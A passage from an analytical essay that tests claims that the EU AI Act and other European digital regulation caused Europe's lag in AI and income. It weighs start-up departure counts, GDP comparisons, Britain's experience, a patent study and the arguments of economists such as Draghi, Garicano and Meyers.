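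Both figures are hard to use. Erixon's article doesn't name the companies or explain how either man established why they had left. The second count covers a shorter period than the first but is almost twice as large, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who is asked. The man who made the second count was also checking a claim he had just heard, so he was looking for companies that fitted it.

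Even a perfect list of departures would need a baseline. Losing 136 AI start-ups would be an exodus if Europe had 500, but hard to notice if it had 10,000. Founders were also moving to the United States for investors and customers before the AI Act existed, and some companies move in the other direction. A better study would follow two groups of AI start-ups from before 2024, one working in high-risk areas such as hiring and the other in areas with almost no duties, such as video games. The Act would be a likely cause if departures rose much more in the first group, but if they rose equally in both, the founders were probably leaving for other reasons. A survey could use the same two groups if it also included founders who had stayed and asked founders to rank their reasons before any mention of regulation.

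Escaping the AI Act is also a doubtful motive for leaving Europe, because the Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever it is based. Anthropic, for example, is in San Francisco and has to comply. A start-up that moves to Texas escapes the Act only if it gives up its European customers. Some founders may do that, and others may want to be far from rules they expect to expand. But a founder who can do without European customers has probably found better customers or investors elsewhere, and might have moved anyway.

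Erixon calls the departures "quite a feat" for a law that had not fully taken effect. He takes the timing as a sign of how frightening the Act is, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the Act caused them.

Teare's other example is a Bloomberg interview in which Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, said that much of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. This example is easier to check because Busch runs a known company and named a sum, so one can later see where the money went. But Busch also had a reason to sound alarmed, because the interview appeared in April 2026, while the EU was still negotiating the Digital Omnibus. The final text moved AI in machinery mainly under a separate law.

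Erixon's best point, which he takes from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, is that people judge a policy by the effects they can see and overlook the ones they can't. A delayed iPhone feature is visible because Apple announced it. But if a founder in Munich reads the high-risk rules and decides to make a game instead of a hiring tool, that decision won't appear in a list of delayed products or departing companies. Neither will a job applicant who, without the rules, would have been turned away by a faulty hiring tool.

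## Evidence from economic comparisons

Teare's figures of $35,000 for Europe and $85,000 for the United States imply that Americans have 2.4 times the income of Europeans. His American figure is close, but his European one is too low. World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for the European Union* put the EU at $43,305 per head in 2024. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States* gives $84,534 for the United States, a ratio of 1.95.

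Teare may have compared an inflation-adjusted figure for the EU with an unadjusted one for the United States. The World Bank also publishes incomes in 2015 prices, to remove the effect of inflation, and FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the European Union* puts the EU's 2024 figure at $34,896. Trading Economics, a statistics website, prints almost the same number without mentioning the adjustment, so the mistake is easy to make. The matching American figure, from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, is $66,356. Using $85,000 instead counts nine years of American inflation as income.

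Exchange rates exaggerate the gap too, because a dollar buys more in most of Europe than in America. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by converting incomes into "international dollars", each of which buys as much as a US dollar buys in the United States (Our World in Data, 2026). The American figure therefore stays the same, while the European one rises to $62,455 (Statistics Times, *GDP per capita of European Union*, 2026) and the ratio falls to 1.35.

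| Measure | EU 2014 | US 2014 | US ÷ EU | EU 2024 | US 2024 | US ÷ EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $35,590 | $54,973 | 1.54 | $43,305 | $84,534 | 1.95 |
| Purchasing power parity | $37,384 | $54,973 | 1.47 | $62,455 | $84,534 | 1.35 |
| 2015 prices and exchange rates | $30,118 | $55,394 | 1.84 | $34,896 | $66,356 | 1.90 |

American income is 143 percent higher than European income on Teare's numbers, 95 percent higher at market exchange rates and 35 percent higher at purchasing power parity. Purchasing power parity is the best guide to how well people live, since Europeans pay European prices for most things. Market rates matter for AI because a European company pays the world price for chips and must compete with Californian salaries.

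The EU average also covers very different countries. *Purchasing power parities and GDP per capita in the EU*, from Bulgaria's statistical office (NSI), gives Eurostat estimates for 2025 in which GDP per capita is 68 percent of the average in Greece and Bulgaria and 239 percent in Luxembourg. HistorySaid's *European Union*, which uses slightly older data, puts the Netherlands at $86,174, just above the United States at $85,810. The Netherlands is subject to the same GDPR, DMA and AI Act as Greece, so these laws evidently don't stop a country from reaching an American income, though they may make every member poorer than it would otherwise be.

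### A decade of falling behind

Teare also said Europe had been doing badly for a decade. At market exchange rates he seems to be right, since the ratio of American to European income rose from 1.54 to 1.95. But much of that rise came from the fall of the euro. Between 2014 and 2015 alone, European income fell by 14 percent in dollars, while in constant prices it rose by 2 percent. At purchasing power parity, Europe has gained on America since 2014. In constant prices it has lost a little ground, growing 16 percent against America's 20.

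In *Europe v America*, the economist Paul Krugman explains that America can grow faster in constant prices without pulling ahead at purchasing power parity, because the two economies produce different things. Suppose America makes computers and Europe makes cars, and America doubles its output of computers while their price halves. In constant prices American output has doubled, but it still buys the same number of cars, and Europeans now get their computers at half price. Krugman concludes that Europe has no reason to envy America's technology sector. His argument assumes that Europeans can buy American technology, and Teare complains that they often can't.

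The timing also differs from what Teare suggested. In constant prices, the EU economy grew by 10.5 percent from 2014 to 2019, slightly more than the 9.7 percent in the United States. The EU fell behind only after 2019, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Teare could point out that these were the first two full years after ChatGPT appeared, and that the GDPR was in force. But AI was probably still too new to account for much of the difference, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices far more in Europe than in America.

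The AI Act can't explain the income gap between the United States and Europe. It entered into force in August 2024, and American income was already 1.8 times European income in constant prices in 1990, before the EU had any of its present digital laws. The long-standing culture of caution that Teare describes could explain such an old gap, but so could shallow capital markets, two dozen languages or longer holidays, so the gap by itself gives little reason to prefer his explanation.

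### Britain as a comparison

A fair test would compare places that are alike except for the law, over several years before and after its duties begin. It would also measure outcomes that the law affects more directly than national income, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and whether they become more productive. Nobody can run that test on the high-risk rules until well after December 2027. A comparison with Britain is a rough substitute. Britain left the EU in 2020 and kept its own version of the GDPR, but the AI Act doesn't apply there.

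British AI companies raised €12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than those of the whole EU, according to *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain's AI industry* (Munchau, 2026). The figure is striking because Britain has only about a seventh of the EU's population. But London was Europe's main centre for venture capital long before the AI Act, and a few very large deals can decide a half-year total. British companies must also comply with the Act when they sell in the EU, so investing in London doesn't avoid it altogether.

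Patent data point the other way. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, reports that AI patent applications grew by 51 percent in Britain and 87 percent in the EU. The paper treats April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, as the start of the Act's effect, and its main test has only one year of data after that, so the patents show at most how inventors reacted to a draft. Neither comparison comes close to settling the matter, though the investment figure is recent enough for the Act to have influenced it.

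### Draghi and Garicano on regulation

Critics of regulation most often cite a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Raluca Csernatoni (2025) says the report traced Europe's problems largely to inconsistent and restrictive rules. According to Tomić and Dragičević, Draghi argued that complying with these rules diverts companies' money from research to paperwork.

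But Draghi also gave reasons that have little to do with digital law. In the passages Csernatoni cites, he called for better broadband, cloud computing and digital skills. He also noted that EU companies attracted $8 billion in AI venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States, and wrote that the technology sector largely explains the productivity gap between the two economies. This is the best support so far for Teare's assumption that a country grows more slowly if it misses out on new technology.

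Zach Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, emphasises Europe's weakness in using technology rather than in making it. American service companies became much more productive in the 1990s by adopting computers and the internet, and European ones largely missed out. Services are about 70 percent of Europe's economy, so missing out again with AI would be expensive. If Meyers is right, letting in American products would help Europe even if it never produced a company like Google. But Europe first missed out two decades before the GDPR, so it can evidently be slow to adopt technology even without its current laws.

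The economist Luis Garicano argues more directly against the AI Act in *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post on his blog, Silicon Continent. An American entrepreneur in Palo Alto told him about a product that adapts school lessons to what each child doesn't yet understand. The entrepreneur wouldn't bring it to Europe because he expected it to become illegal there. Garicano explains that the Act treats software that evaluates learning as high-risk and bans outright the useful feature of detecting a pupil's frustration and adjusting to it. The GDPR adds limits on collecting data and on automated decisions about children.

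"Illegal" is an exaggeration, since a company may sell a high-risk system once it has met the requirements. Even so, the AI Act itself is the main obstacle in this case, which was not true of any of the delayed products. Meyers independently calls the Act's categories crude and gives the same example of educational software. The founder's account is still only one conversation with an unnamed source, who was reacting to duties that the Digital Omnibus has since postponed.

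Garicano's statistics are less convincing. He writes that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, and that the Act looks designed to widen this gap. But the Act's rules for such models didn't apply until August 2025, so they can't have produced the 2024 figures. China also came second even though it has its own approval system.

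Garicano argues that the EU regulates so much because its budget is only about 1 percent of its members' income. An ambitious official in Brussels can't spend money, so he proposes a law instead. The people who negotiated every detail of the law are then reluctant to admit that it was a mistake. Teare blames a fear of technology, but on Garicano's account Brussels would produce too many laws even if its officials were enthusiastic about AI. If so, giving the EU a larger budget might reduce regulation more than changing the culture would.

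In a September 2025 speech, Draghi proposed suspending the high-risk phase "until we better understand its drawbacks", a more modest step than repeal. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, went further and told a Swiss newspaper that he now doubted whether AI should have its own law.

### Capital, divided markets and computing power

Csernatoni thinks risk-averse investors, a digital market split along national lines, and dependence on foreign infrastructure hold European AI back far more than regulation does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2 percent.

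These numbers show that Europe is behind, but they don't identify the cause. Venture capital could be scarce because European pension funds are cautious, or because investors expect regulation to reduce profits. Csernatoni doesn't try to measure how much each cause contributes, but she helps Teare's case by conceding that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors before they start. If so, exaggerated criticism of the AI Act could itself cause some of the damage that critics attribute to the law.

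Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, now works at the venture capital firm Hiro Capital. At a conference in September 2026, he called the AI Act "a dog's dinner" because legislators had added rules for generative AI to a bill they had written before ChatGPT. He said the Act could put European AI companies at a serious disadvantage. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said Europe's problem was capital and a fragmented market. His criticism of the Act makes it hard to dismiss this view as a defence of Brussels.

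Clegg's own example suggests that fragmentation and regulation are partly the same problem. The EU has 27 national data protection authorities, Germany alone has 17, and all of them apply the GDPR. A start-up that has to satisfy several of them faces a divided market because of how Europe enforces its law. Economists who list fragmentation and regulation as rival causes may therefore underestimate the harm from regulation.

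Computing power is easier to separate from the AI Act, which doesn't regulate the building of data centres. Alex Petropoulos of the Arq Foundation says in WIRED Greece's *Άλεξ Πετρόπουλος* (2026) that Europe has 5 percent of the world's computing power for AI and America 80 percent. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one...* (2026) reports that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants to raise Europe's share to 15 percent by 2030. Repealing the AI Act would not provide the money or electricity for this. Slow building permits may well be part of the cautious culture Teare has in mind, but he would have to make that argument separately. The shortage also hurts companies that train models more than those that only use them, which can rent American capacity.

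### What the patent study measured

Among the sources here, only Tomić and Dragičević try to estimate how much of Europe's lag behind the United States is due to regulation. They compared 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to explain the gap between the EU and the United States in research and development spending as a share of GDP. Strict regulation explained about 2 percent of the gap, and the margin of error included zero. Divided capital markets explained 51 percent, the mix of industries 48 percent and public research spending 34 percent.

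Those shares already add up to well over 100 percent because the causes overlap, so they shouldn't be read as separate parts of a total. A bigger difficulty is that they measured regulation with an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers things like licensing and state ownership across the economy, rather than with a measure of the GDPR, the DMA or the AI Act. The finding is a good reason to doubt that business regulation in general explains Europe's low research spending, but it is little evidence about AI products and no direct evidence about income.

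Their patent results have a similar limit. AI patent applications grew by 98 percent in the EU and 79 percent in the United States, but by 102 percent in the rest of the world. Teare's claim about missing products could be true without affecting these figures, because European inventors can keep filing patents even if Apple withholds an assistant from European iPhones.

The GDPR is a cleaner test because the EU passed it without large subsidies for privacy technology, whereas it was spending heavily on chips and digital research around the time of the AI Act. After 2018, privacy patents grew by 23 percent in Europe and 47 percent in America. But among patents with international teams or owners, which tend to be more valuable, Europe grew faster, by 71 percent against 44. The paper also compares the EU with an artificial "EU", built from American and Japanese data, that matched the real one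 before 2018. The real EU then fell behind, but the gap could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence of harm, and it doesn't justify the paper's confident conclusion that the "deregulation thesis" has no empirical support.

The paper also claims to refute a brain drain, because European companies file more AI patents with inventors living in America than American companies do with inventors living in Europe. But a French researcher who moves to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor in this data. The data therefore can't identify the people who left, and it doesn't refute the reports of companies leaving.

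### Too many rules or badly written ones

Meyers, who works at the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, helps to distinguish two complaints that Teare combines. One is that Europe regulates too much, and the other is that it writes and enforces its laws badly. Teare's objection to treating AI as a danger to control is about the amount of regulation, but his objection to the "layers" that slow everything down could be about either.

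Meyers is fairly relaxed about the amount of regulation, because even developers of high-risk systems need only reduce risks as far as is reasonable. He thinks other factors seem to matter much more for Europe's weak growth, though he takes this from the legal scholar Anu Bradford and doesn't measure it himself. He says companies appear to have delayed some AI features partly because of the Act, but gives no examples.

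He worries more about quality. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, so an investor may fund a product that later faces duties nobody planned for. Countries have also given the same job to different kinds of authority, and a data protection office may read the law quite differently from a product safety office. He even regrets the loss of the AI Liability Directive, because it might have clarified who was responsible when something went wrong.

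If Europe has too many rules, it should repeal some, but if its rules are badly made, it needs clearer texts and more consistent enforcement. Meyers suggests that the EU's AI Office should be much more assertive in providing that enforcement. This would give Brussels officials more power, which Teare is unlikely to want, but it might get American products to European customers sooner than enforcement by 27 national authorities would.
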